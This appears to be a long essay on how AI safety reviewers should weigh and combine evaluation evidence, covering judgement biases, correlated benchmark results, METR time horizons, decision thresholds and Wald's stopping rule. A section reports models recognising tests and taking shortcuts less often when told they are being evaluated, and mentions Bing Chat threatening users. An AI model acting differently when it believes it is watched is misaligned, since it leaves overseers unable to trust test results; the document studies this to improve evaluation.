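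Piccione and Rubinstein show how averaging could affect a group decision. Two jurors initially think a defendant is 10% likely to be guilty, and each privately receives a clue that is right 90% of the time. They convict only if both vote guilty, and each wants to be about 89% sure of guilt before convicting. One incriminating clue raises the probability to 50%, and two raise it to 90%. Jurors who follow Bayes' rule can each vote according to their own clue, because they know their vote matters only if the other juror also has an incriminating clue. Jurors who average the two clues stay at 50% and acquit everyone. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that most real jurors wouldn't reason so elaborately about when their vote matters, but a committee that shares its evidence openly could still make the mistake of averaging it.

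Edwards and his colleagues knew decades earlier that people tend to average evidence, and tried to use that tendency. In *Developing the Technology of Probabilistic Inference* (Eils, Seaver and Edwards, 1977), students saw up to four sticks, each painted part yellow and part blue. The sticks came from one of two populations, one with more yellow on average. Ten students marked their total certainty on a logarithmic odds scale as each stick appeared. Another ten marked their average certainty per stick, and the researchers multiplied each answer by the number of sticks.

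The students who gave a total moved, on average, only 28% as far in log odds as they should have. The multiplied averages moved 126% as far. In a second experiment, with 90 students, the figures were 37% and 137%. Another group in that experiment judged each stick separately and overstated its strength by 36%, almost the same as the students who averaged.

In the five-result example, a reviewer who captured only 37% of the evidence would end at about 16% after five positives. The averaging method would instead overstate the evidence and take the reviewer to about 86%.

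In the stick experiments, students exaggerated single items, kept the exaggeration when they averaged, and lost most of the evidence when they had to give a total. Misaggregation could explain these results, but so could a tendency to avoid extreme answers, because an average never has to be an extreme number. Eils and colleagues accept that their experiments do not directly test the cause. They also found that students exaggerated the least informative sticks the most, by 77%, compared with 18% for the most informative. This agrees with what Augenblick and colleagues found with playing cards more than forty years later.

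### Proportions and large samples

People who average results, or judge by the proportion that came out positive, ignore how many results there were. Griffin and Tversky's participants seem to have done this when they gave less extreme answers for larger samples. *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* (Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, 2014) gives two of the median answers in its appendix: 80% for four signals against one, and 60% for ten against seven. The correct answer is 77% in both cases, and the 60% that participants gave after seventeen signals is what a single signal would justify.

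Griffin and Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence, such as the proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses, from its weight, such as the number of tosses. They found that people respond too much to strength and too little to weight. Massey and Wu (2005) illustrate this in *Detecting Regime Shifts* with a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time. Getting 32 heads in 60 tosses is better evidence that the coin favours heads than getting four in five, because heads are ahead by four instead of three, but four in five seems more convincing. Starting from even odds, the probability that the coin favours heads is 96.7% after the longer series and 92.7% after the shorter one.

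In the five-result example, a capable model should test positive 60% of the time. Three positives in five tests and twelve in twenty both match that rate, but the first should raise the reviewer's estimate from 5% to 12.1%, and the second from 5% to 71.0%. A reviewer who looks only at the proportion would treat them the same. Real evaluation results are often mixed, so this mistake may be more common than failing to count five positives in a row.

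Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond suggest a deeper reason why large samples fail to persuade. They propose that people don't quite believe the law of large numbers, by which the proportion in a growing random sample settles at the true rate. Someone may know that a coin is fair and still think that a thousand tosses could easily give 60% heads. Such a person reasons as if each batch of tosses had its own rate, somewhere near 50%. Even an enormous batch would then leave room for doubt, because its rate might have been unusual.

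Suppose the reviewer in the five-result example thinks this way about each batch of tests. For a capable model, they think the batch's rate of positives is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. For a harmless model, it is 10% or 50%. The averages are still 60% and 30%, so a single positive still has a ratio of 2. But five positives in one batch have a ratio of only 10.8 instead of 32, since a harmless model with a 50% rate could produce them fairly easily. The way the results are grouped now changes the answer:

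| How the five positives arrive | Final probability |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 62.7% |
| A batch of two, then a batch of three | 42.5% |
| All in one batch | 36.3% |

The rates are invented, but any reviewer of this type will learn less from a single report than from the same results sent separately. Learning less would be right if the tests in a batch shared a source of error. Sending the results separately might not help much, since Sarnoff's participants seemed to regroup signals that had arrived one by one.

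People can distrust large samples and still trust small ones too much. They also tend to think that a short series should resemble the population it came from, so after one positive they expect a negative. The appendix adapts an earlier model of Rabin's, in which people imagine that signals are drawn in pairs from a small urn, without replacement. If the urn holds ten balls, six are positive for a capable model and three for a harmless one. The probability of drawing two positives is 1 in 3 for the capable model and 1 in 15 for the harmless one, a ratio of 5 where the correct ratio is 4. After five positives in a row, a reviewer who reasons this way would put the probability that the model is capable at 72.5%, ten points too high. Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond expect people with both beliefs to overreact to small samples and underreact to large ones, which is what Griffin and Tversky found.

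Some distrust of large samples may even be useful. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, consider someone choosing between several explanations, none of which is true. A strict Bayesian grows more and more confident in the explanation that fits least badly. Someone who reacts less and less to each new observation can keep giving weight to several explanations and make better predictions as a result. The proof concerns the very long run, so it gives little reason to update slowly after only five tests.

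### When the truth can change

A capability may also appear between tests, for instance because the developer has trained the model further. The reviewer then has to judge both how reliable a warning is and how likely such a change was in the first place. Massey and Wu propose that people attend mainly to the warning and too little to these two factors, a tendency they call system neglect. It implies that people will react in much the same way to a noisy signal in a stable world and a precise signal in an unstable one, although the second deserves a much larger reaction.

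In their first experiment, 40 participants at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw series of ten balls. Each series started with draws from a mostly red urn, but before any draw the computer could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew the chance of a switch (2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw) and the likelihood ratio of each ball (1.5, 3 or 9). After every ball, they gave the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more money for accurate answers.

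After a blue ball, the median estimate rose by 8.4 percentage points when it should have risen by 15.8. People moved too little in 11 of the 12 combinations. System neglect doesn't predict this general shortfall, but it does predict where the shortfall should be largest. The shortfall was 11.5 points with the most precise signals and most frequent switches, and 3.4 points with the noisiest signals and rarest switches. But the correct movement was also much smaller in the second case, and people made only 39% of it, compared with 50% in the first, so these medians don't settle whether the prediction holds.

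Better evidence comes from a model Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers, which estimates how participants treated each chance of a switch and each type of ball. On the first draw, they behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were 3.4% and a 20% chance were 10%. They treated a ball with a ratio of 1.5 as if its ratio were 2.1, and one with a ratio of 9 as if it were 5.6. The next table uses these estimates to calculate what a typical participant would say if the first ball were blue.

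| Ratio of the ball | Chance of a switch | Correct probability | Typical participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (noisy) | 2% | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 1.5 (noisy) | 20% | 27.3% | 18.6% |
| 9 (precise) | 2% | 15.5% | 16.3% |
| 9 (precise) | 20% | 69.2% | 38.1% |

Other researchers have since repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and found the same pattern. The participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as 3.7% and a 10% chance as 6.5%. They read a ratio of 1.5 as about 2, and a ratio of 9 as only 3.5. Another 30 people did a version in which no switch could happen and misjudged the balls in a similar way. So part of the effect is the same tendency to exaggerate weak signals and discount strong ones that people showed with the playing cards, and has nothing to do with change.

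AI reviewers probably belong in the second row of the table, because their tests are noisy and developers update models often. These reviewers give too much weight to the test and too little to the chance that the model has changed, and the two errors have opposite effects. On Massey and Wu's estimates the second error is larger, so the reviewer underestimates the probability that a new capability has appeared. The same reviewer would overestimate it if a new capability were very unlikely to have appeared since the last round of testing.

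### Too little movement or too much

People are likely to revise their estimates too much after a single very weak result, after a short run of results that all agree, or when the latest result contradicts the earlier ones. They are likely to revise too little when the results are individually strong, when they get a long, mixed series in one report, or when the capability could easily have appeared since the last test. Starting from someone else's estimate also seems to make them more cautious. But most of these experiments began at even odds. If a reviewer starts at 5%, base-rate neglect can hide the fact that they are revising too little over the first few results.

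One safety board could make both kinds of error about the same model. In March, it hears that a red-team attack has succeeded, with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, and spends an anxious meeting on evidence that should raise a 5% estimate only to 5.3%. In September, it receives a report on twenty tests like those in the five-result example, twelve of them positive. Members call the results mixed and ask for more testing, although the correct probability has reached 71%.

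## When results overlap and a smaller change of belief is correct

Twelve positives in twenty tests justify an estimate of 71% only if the tests are independent. If the tests share a fault, a board that calls the results mixed may be closer to the truth than one that relies on the 71% estimate.

Multiplying the tests' likelihood ratios requires only that the results be independent given whether the model has the capability (conditional independence). Good tests of hacking ability should still agree across models, because capable models pass most of them and weak models fail most of them, and the multiplication already accounts for this. It gives the wrong answer when results also agree for some other reason, such as a grading error that affects all the tests.

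### How double counting works

Suppose the test results in the five-result example have a correlation of 0.5, both among models that have the capability and among models that lack it. (A correlation of 0 means the results are unrelated within each group, and 1 means the tests always give the same result.) After one positive, the chance of a second rises from 60% to 80% for a model with the capability, and from 30% to 65% for a model without it. The likelihood ratio of the second positive is therefore 80/65, or 1.23, so two positives raise the probability that the model has the capability from 5% to 11.5%. A reviewer who multiplied the odds by 2 again for the second positive would count the shared cause twice and get 17.4%.

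For a longer series, there is a formula that is exact when scores follow a normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation ρ:

effective number of results = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance of their error by n. If the errors are correlated, they cancel less, and the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of one score, where ρ is the correlation between any two errors. The reciprocal of this factor is the number of independent scores whose average would be equally precise. If all n scores are identical, together they shift the log odds by that number times the shift from one score.

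With a correlation of 0.5, five results count as 1.67 independent ones. They multiply the odds by 3.2 instead of 32, so the reviewer should end at a probability of 14.3%, not 62.7%.

| Correlation | Five results count as | Probability after five positives | Limit for any number of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 62.7% | none |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 38.5% | 98.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 26.5% | 62.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 14.3% | 17.4% |
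| 0.8 | 1.19 | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The limits exist because the effective number of tests cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, a hundred tests provide slightly less evidence than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits more generally and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". A reviewer with an action threshold of 20% could be right not to act even after fifty of these positives.

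Most AI tests like those in the running example are pass or fail, so the formula is only a guide. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the five tests are really one test repeated, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two is again 0.5, but the correct probability after five positives is 10.6%.

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) explain why a correlation between sources isn't enough to determine how to combine their evidence. Two doctors who agree on a diagnosis may have read the same test results, spoken to each other, or had similar training. Each of these could produce the same correlation but calls for a different model. A repeated result from one source can even strengthen the evidence. If we doubt that a device works at all, a second positive from it makes it less likely that the device produces only noise.

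### Shared benchmarks and shared methods

Developers often run the same benchmark on one model after another. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. Flaws in the tests or instructions made 59.4% of the audited problems extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for the most capable model or person. OpenAI also probed three models, one of its own and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions.

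These two faults push scores in opposite directions. Flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. Leaked answers raise scores, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A reviewer who treated each score near 80% as new evidence of slowing progress would have been counting the effect of the same flawed problems several times. The small gains may also have come from leaked answers, in which case they were not repeated evidence of growing skill.

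OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An audit by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the 30% estimate is right, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, and some of the broken tasks had tests too lax to catch an incomplete solution.

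The two coding benchmarks are less independent than they look, because both take their tasks from the history of software projects, whose developers wrote the tests for each task to check one particular change. Replacing the first benchmark with the second left that source of error in place.

A shared statistical method can have a similar effect. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To do this, it fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on about 230 tasks. Until 3 March 2026, a penalty in METR's procedure made the curves slightly too shallow. METR (2026) explained later that month that the penalty tended to lower the estimates for weak models and raise those for strong ones. Fixing it cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

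Anyone who treated each new record as fresh evidence of fast progress counted the same mistake each time. But the mistake was small. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons on the original plot doubled every four months. At that rate, they would recover from a 20% cut in less than six weeks.

Other weaknesses affect the whole series. In January, METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR later concluded that most of its longest task lengths are probably too high, which would inflate the horizons of all the strongest models together. METR (2026) also points out that a model's horizons at 20%, 50% and 80% success are not fully independent findings, because one curve with two parameters produces all three.

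METR already gives less weight to tasks that overlap. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen therefore counts as four tasks, which is what the effective-number formula gives for a correlation of 0.2.

To find out what a model can do, testers run it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and limit its time and the amount of text it can process. A poor scaffold or a tight limit can lower every result from that set-up. The research group Epoch AI says on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its scaffold for this benchmark in February 2026. Scores from the old scaffold share its limitations, so several low scores together are weak evidence that models lack an ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes using a small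 set of trial tasks to choose a scaffold for each model. A bad choice would affect that model's entire evaluation.

### Models that recognise tests

Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and this can bias a whole run of reassuring results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour. The model took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% without, 53% with). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

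Suppose we run such a test ten times and see no shortcuts. A model that takes shortcuts 34% of the time would pass all ten runs only 1.6% of the time, so the result seems to rule out that rate. But if the model recognises the test and lowers its rate to 7%, it would pass all ten 48% of the time. More runs of the same test won't show how often it takes shortcuts elsewhere.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether models respect warnings. The success rate was 61.3% in runs where the model worked out the test's purpose, and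 22.8% where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The tests only approximately matched real use, but Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while naming the right or wrong objective moved their performance substantially in opposite directions.

A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model's recognition of a test always hides danger. Developers could help by measuring the effect of that recognition. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how, or how much, the recognition changed the model's behaviour. Without that information,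 a reader knows that many results may share a bias but not which way to correct them.

### Results that reviewers never see

Testers run many tests on each model, and a reviewer who sees only some of the results can draw the wrong conclusion even if the tests are independent. On ten tests like those in the five-result example, a harmless model has a 97% chance of at least one positive result, and a capable model is almost certain to have one. Knowing only that at least one test was positive therefore gives a likelihood ratio of just 1.03.

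Selective reporting can do much more damage than that. Suppose a developer runs ten tests and gets five positives and five negatives, so the correct probability is 9.3%. A reviewer who doesn't realise that some results were left out could combine the reported ones correctly and still calculate 62.7% from the positives alone, or 0.3% from the negatives alone.

Published evaluation results are incomplete for several reasons, not all of them suspicious. METR warns that its time horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models because its capacity is limited. Its policy is to publish every estimate it can stand behind for a public model, which should at least prevent it from choosing results by whether they are alarming.

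In its 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outside readers can take METR's word for the conclusion, but they can't check how much the removed pieces of evidence overlap.

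### How much overlap can excuse

Even complete overlap doesn't justify ignoring the results, since five positives from copies of the same test still count as one positive. A reviewer who keeps their estimate at 5% needs evidence that the test carries no information, meaning that its likelihood ratio is 1.

The same discount applies to clean results. Five independent clean results would lower the estimate from 5% to 0.3%. If they count as only 1.67 results, the estimate falls only to 2.0%, which is more than six times as high. A safety board that discounts warnings for overlap but counts every clean result in full biases its method towards reassurance.

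Results from unrelated methods also need a smaller discount. Suppose three of the five positives come from one method and two from another, with a correlation of 0.5 within each method and none between them. The five count as 2.83 independent results, and the correct probability is 27.3%, nearly double the figure when all five come from a single method. That is above the action threshold of 20%, so the reviewer should now act.

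OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that search for failures. In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, while Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions. These methods should share fewer errors than five versions of one benchmark. They are not wholly independent, because all four assessors rely on access that OpenAI grants. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

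Forecasts by different authors aren't independent evidence if they rely on the same data. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that several famous forecasts of rapid AI progress build on METR's concept and data. Three such forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than three independent ones would. Naam compares them with records of how people at OpenAI and Google use AI, and concludes that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. These records are a different source of evidence, and they support a lower estimate.

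A cautious reviewer may also not have thought about overlap. Pilditch and colleagues report that people generally fail to appreciate how redundant sources are when they share evidence, although people seem to judge the effect of shared backgrounds more accurately. If safety reviewers are like other people, then without training they would give overlapping results too much weight. A small change of belief could still come from misaggregation and be about the right size by accident.

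To justify discounting overlapping results, a reviewer would have to name the shared cause, show that it could produce these results in a model without the capability, and estimate how large its effect is. The reviewer could run the tests on models that lack the capability and see whether false alarms occur together, then run them on models that have it and see whether missed detections do. This is a better measure than agreement across all models, because good tests will agree on which models have the capability even if their errors are unrelated.

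The lower the action threshold, the more overlap a reviewer has to show to justify waiting. After five positive results, a correlation of 0.05 is enough to keep the estimate below a threshold of 50%, at 48.6%, but keeping it below a threshold of 20% requires a correlation of at least 0.31. After ten positives, the required correlations rise to about 0.15 and 0.38, so a reviewer who keeps waiting can't rely on the same slight overlap.

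## Waiting for more evidence on purpose

A reviewer can weigh every result correctly, allow for overlap between the results, arrive at the right probability and still do nothing. Whether that is a mistake depends on how bad the consequences of acting and of not acting would be, which can't be learned from the test results.

### The action threshold

Suppose it costs 2 to hold back a harmless model, in lost benefits and wasted work, and 3 to release a dangerous one without stricter safeguards. (Only the ratio matters, not the unit.) Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability. Holding it back is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 2(1 − p). Releasing it is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of 3p. These are equal when

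p = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which here is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. Above 40%, the reviewer should act. Doctors can use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

If the threshold for action is 40% in the five-result example, a reviewer who combines the results correctly acts after the fourth positive result, when their estimate is 45.7%. A reviewer who makes the average errors found in laboratory studies is at 36.8% by then and acts after the fifth. If the threshold is 20%, both act after the third. Misaggregation delays action only if the threshold falls between the two reviewers' estimates.

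| Action threshold | Correct reviewer acts after | Biased reviewer acts after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 positives | 2 positives |
| 20% | 3 | 3 |
| 30% | 4 | 4 |
| 40% | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 60% | 5 | 7 |

A developer may also have a higher threshold than a regulator. Bengio and colleagues point out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to prevent them. Suppose a company bears the full cost of a false alarm but only a third of the cost of a miss. Its costs are 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss, so its threshold is 67%. With perfect reasoning, it would act after the sixth positive, two results later than a regulator who counts all the harm.

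### What one more test is worth

After three positives, the reviewer's estimate is 29.6%. The expected loss is 0.89 from releasing the model and 1.41 from holding it back, so the reviewer should release it if no more evidence is coming.

Now suppose the reviewer can run one more test first. There is a 38.9% chance of a positive result, which would raise the estimate to 45.7%. The reviewer would then hold the model back, with an expected loss of 1.09. A negative result would lower the estimate to 19.4%, and the reviewer would release the model, with an expected loss of 0.58. The average of these losses, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.78. Without the test, the expected loss is 0.89, so the test is worth 0.11.

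But waiting can also cause harm. Suppose the company postpones the release during the test, but its staff keep using the model without the stricter safeguards. Any harm from this use adds to the losses already counted. If the expected harm during the wait is below 0.11, the reviewer should wait. If it is higher, the reviewer should decide now, which at 29.6% means releasing the model.

After the fourth positive, the reviewer is above the threshold, but another test would be worth even more, at 0.21. A negative would lower the estimate from 45.7% to 32.5% and spare them a probable false alarm. If each wait carries a penalty of 0.10, a reviewer should run another test whenever their estimate is between about 29% and 50%. They would wait after the third and fourth positives and hold the model back only after the fifth. The biased reviewer, applying the plain 40% threshold, would act on the same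 day.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived such a range for doctors. If the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, they should treat without testing. The test is worth its risks only between the two thresholds. Suppose a patient's chance of heart disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who treats at 50% or above would treat this patient either way, so the test can't improve the decision.

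Judging tests one at a time can be misleading here too. After two positives, the reviewer's probability is 17.4%. One more positive would raise it to only 29.6%, still below the threshold, so a single further test can't change the decision and is worth nothing. Two more positives would raise it to 45.7%, so a plan to run two tests is worth about 0.04. A board may stop testing too soon if it considers only whether each proposed test could change its decision.

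Better tests justify longer waits. A test that flags 90% of capable models and 10% of harmless ones would be worth 0.66 after three positives, six times as much as the weak test. A perfect test would be worth at most 0.89, the entire expected loss. A reviewer who says they are waiting for better evidence should therefore be able to say which test they expect, when it will arrive, and which result would change their decision.

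### Wald's rule for stopping

Board members may disagree about the prior and about how bad each possible outcome would be. They can still agree in advance on how often they are willing to be wrong, and use a method that the statistician Abraham Wald invented during the Second World War.

The US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method was to fix the number of rounds in advance, say at 1,000, and prefer a design that won more than 53% of them. As QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts, Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this could be wasteful, because a seasoned ordnance officer might see within a few hundred rounds that one design was clearly better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, of the government's Statistical Research Group, couldn't fully solve the problem and passed it on to Wald.

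Wald's test offers three choices after each observation: accept one hypothesis, accept the other, or take another observation. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios as results come in and stops when the product reaches one of two boundaries:

alarm boundary = (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate

all-clear boundary = miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, the alarm boundary is 0.90/0.05, or 18, and the all-clear boundary is about 0.105. In the five-result example, the product after each positive is 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. It is still just below the alarm boundary after the fourth positive and crosses it with the fifth. Reaching the all-clear boundary would also take five negatives in a row, since four bring the product down only to 0.107.

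Most series are mixed and take longer. For tests of this quality, Wald's approximations give an average of roughly a dozen results before a decision, whether or not the model has the capability. A design with a fixed number of tests and the same error rates would need more than twenty. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer results on average. With much stronger evidence and the same target error rates, one of QuantEcon's simulations took an average of 1.59 observations to reach a decision.

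Wald's method also limits the risk that a reviewer who keeps testing will eventually raise a false alarm. A harmless model will almost certainly produce at least one positive result if the reviewer runs enough tests. But if the tests are independent and the likelihood ratios are right, the chance that the product of the ratios ever reaches 18 for a harmless model is at most 1 in 18, however long the testing goes on.

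The boundaries don't depend on the prior, which makes them easier to agree on, but it also means that an alarm alone doesn't show how likely a model is to have the capability. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have it. At the chosen error rates, the test raises the alarm for 45 of those 50 and for about 48 of the 950 without it, so slightly more than half of the alarms are false. That may be acceptable if the response is a temporary hold, but not if it is to abandon the model. Wald's test also reduces the number of observations needed without accounting for the harm a dangerous model does while testing continues. If each test takes a month, a board might need to lower the alarm boundary and accept more false alarms so that it can act sooner.

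### When a choice is irreversible

So far, we have assumed that a miss does the same harm whether or not the reviewer can later correct it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a stretch of wilderness when nobody yet knows its future value. If we leave the land alone, we can still develop it later, but we can't restore it once we have built on it. If we expect to learn more about the land's value, being able to decide later is worth something, even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

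The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, and nobody can recall them afterwards. After three positives, publishing now has an expected benefit of 0.52 (a 70.4% chance of gaining 2, minus a 29.6% chance of losing 3), so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours publishing. But if the developer runs one more test and publishes only after a negative, the expected benefit rises to 0.63, so the value of the test is again 0.11.

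If the developer could withdraw the model after a bad result, it could release the model now, run the test after release, and risk only the harm done before the result came in. The same 29.6% might justify a release through the developer's own servers, where the developer can cut off access, but not a release of the weights.

For Arrow and Fisher, waiting means leaving the land undeveloped. The equivalent for an AI reviewer is holding the model back, which a slow reviewer fails to do. So option value favours an early hold when the release is hard to reverse and the hold is easy to lift.

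Option value favours waiting when the safeguard is the irreversible step. The OECD notes that policy costs can be irreversible too, as when a policy requires equipment that has only one use. Laws can also be hard to repeal. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the environmental work with Dixit and Pindyck's theory of irreversible business investment, which also finds a positive option value under uncertainty. A regulator considering a permanent licensing system can therefore appeal to option value as a reason to wait, but has to weigh how hard the rule would be to undo against how hard the harm would be to undo.

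Delay is valuable only if it brings information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the future would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed land. AI evidence doesn't always arrive that way. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models did, so months of further benchmarking might not have revealed the problem.

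When evidence comes mainly from use, reviewers may learn more from a small release that the developer can reverse than from a complete hold. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some conclusions about option value change when people can choose how much to develop instead of choosing between all and nothing. A reviewer who could release the model to a few hundred users has that kind of choice, so the all-or-nothing figures above may not apply.

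### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face this choice as the evidence dilemma, in which they risk acting either too early or too late. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the dilemma, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took it up a few months later.

Waiting may not resolve the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons, including that tests don't reliably predict real-world behaviour and that developers keep much of what they know to themselves. A regulator that waits another month will learn little if the results that matter are confidential.

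Legislators' decisions also take effect slowly. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A legislator with a threshold of 40% who waits for the estimate to reach it will have safeguards in place only years after they were needed. The legislator would do better to start drafting when they expect the probability to pass 40% by the time the law applies, although such a forecast is uncertain.

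If-then commitments like Anthropic's could ease the dilemma because they set the response before the evidence comes in. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that other frameworks require developers to provide evidence of safety before a release. If the tests are weak, the choice between these approaches may matter more than the results, because it determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

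### How much evidence to demand

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a loose coalition of politicians, academics and investors who want strong evidence before governments commit themselves. It quotes a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argue that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies.

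This position is easiest to defend for measures that are expensive and hard to reverse. If acting on a false alarm would do a lot of harm, the threshold for action should be high. Supporters also ask governments to consider marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a novice could get the same dangerous help elsewhere, releasing the model does less additional harm. Missing the danger is then less harmful, which also raises the threshold. People who disagree about when a danger will appear may still agree on what evidence should trigger a response.

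However, a threshold as high as 95% would be right only if a false alarm were nineteen times as bad as a miss. In the five-result example, the reviewer would need nine positives in a row to reach that threshold. Someone who demands that much evidence of a catastrophic risk must believe either that needless safeguards would be far worse than the catastrophe, or that much better evidence will arrive before any serious harm occurs.

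Some sceptics would reject this calculation for lack of data. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that there are no past data with which to calibrate estimates of the risk from AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. That is a good reason not to treat 29.6% as a measurement, but a regulator who refuses to give a number still has to decide whether to act. With losses of 2 and 3, doing nothing makes sense only if the probability is below 40% or further evidence is worth the wait. The lack of data is as much a problem for that judgement as for a decision to act.

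Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased, because developers choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A harm without precedent also produces no evidence before it first occurs. If nobody looked for a danger, the lack of evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the reviewer's estimate. It should lower the estimate only if someone looked in a way that would probably have found the danger.

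Their most serious accusation is that industries demand more evidence in order to delay regulation. They say companies did this over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. To show the resemblance, they quote 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter about an AI bill, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also report that five of the seventeen authors of Bommasani's article had company affiliations that it didn't disclose. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name them.

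This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but weak evidence that any particular call for delay is dishonest. People who honestly want to wait would use much the same words as people who are stalling, so the likelihood ratio of those words is close to 1. Also, the warning turned out to be right in all the historical cases. To judge how often calls for more evidence are a mistake, we would also need the cases in which someone asked for more evidence and there turned out to be no danger.

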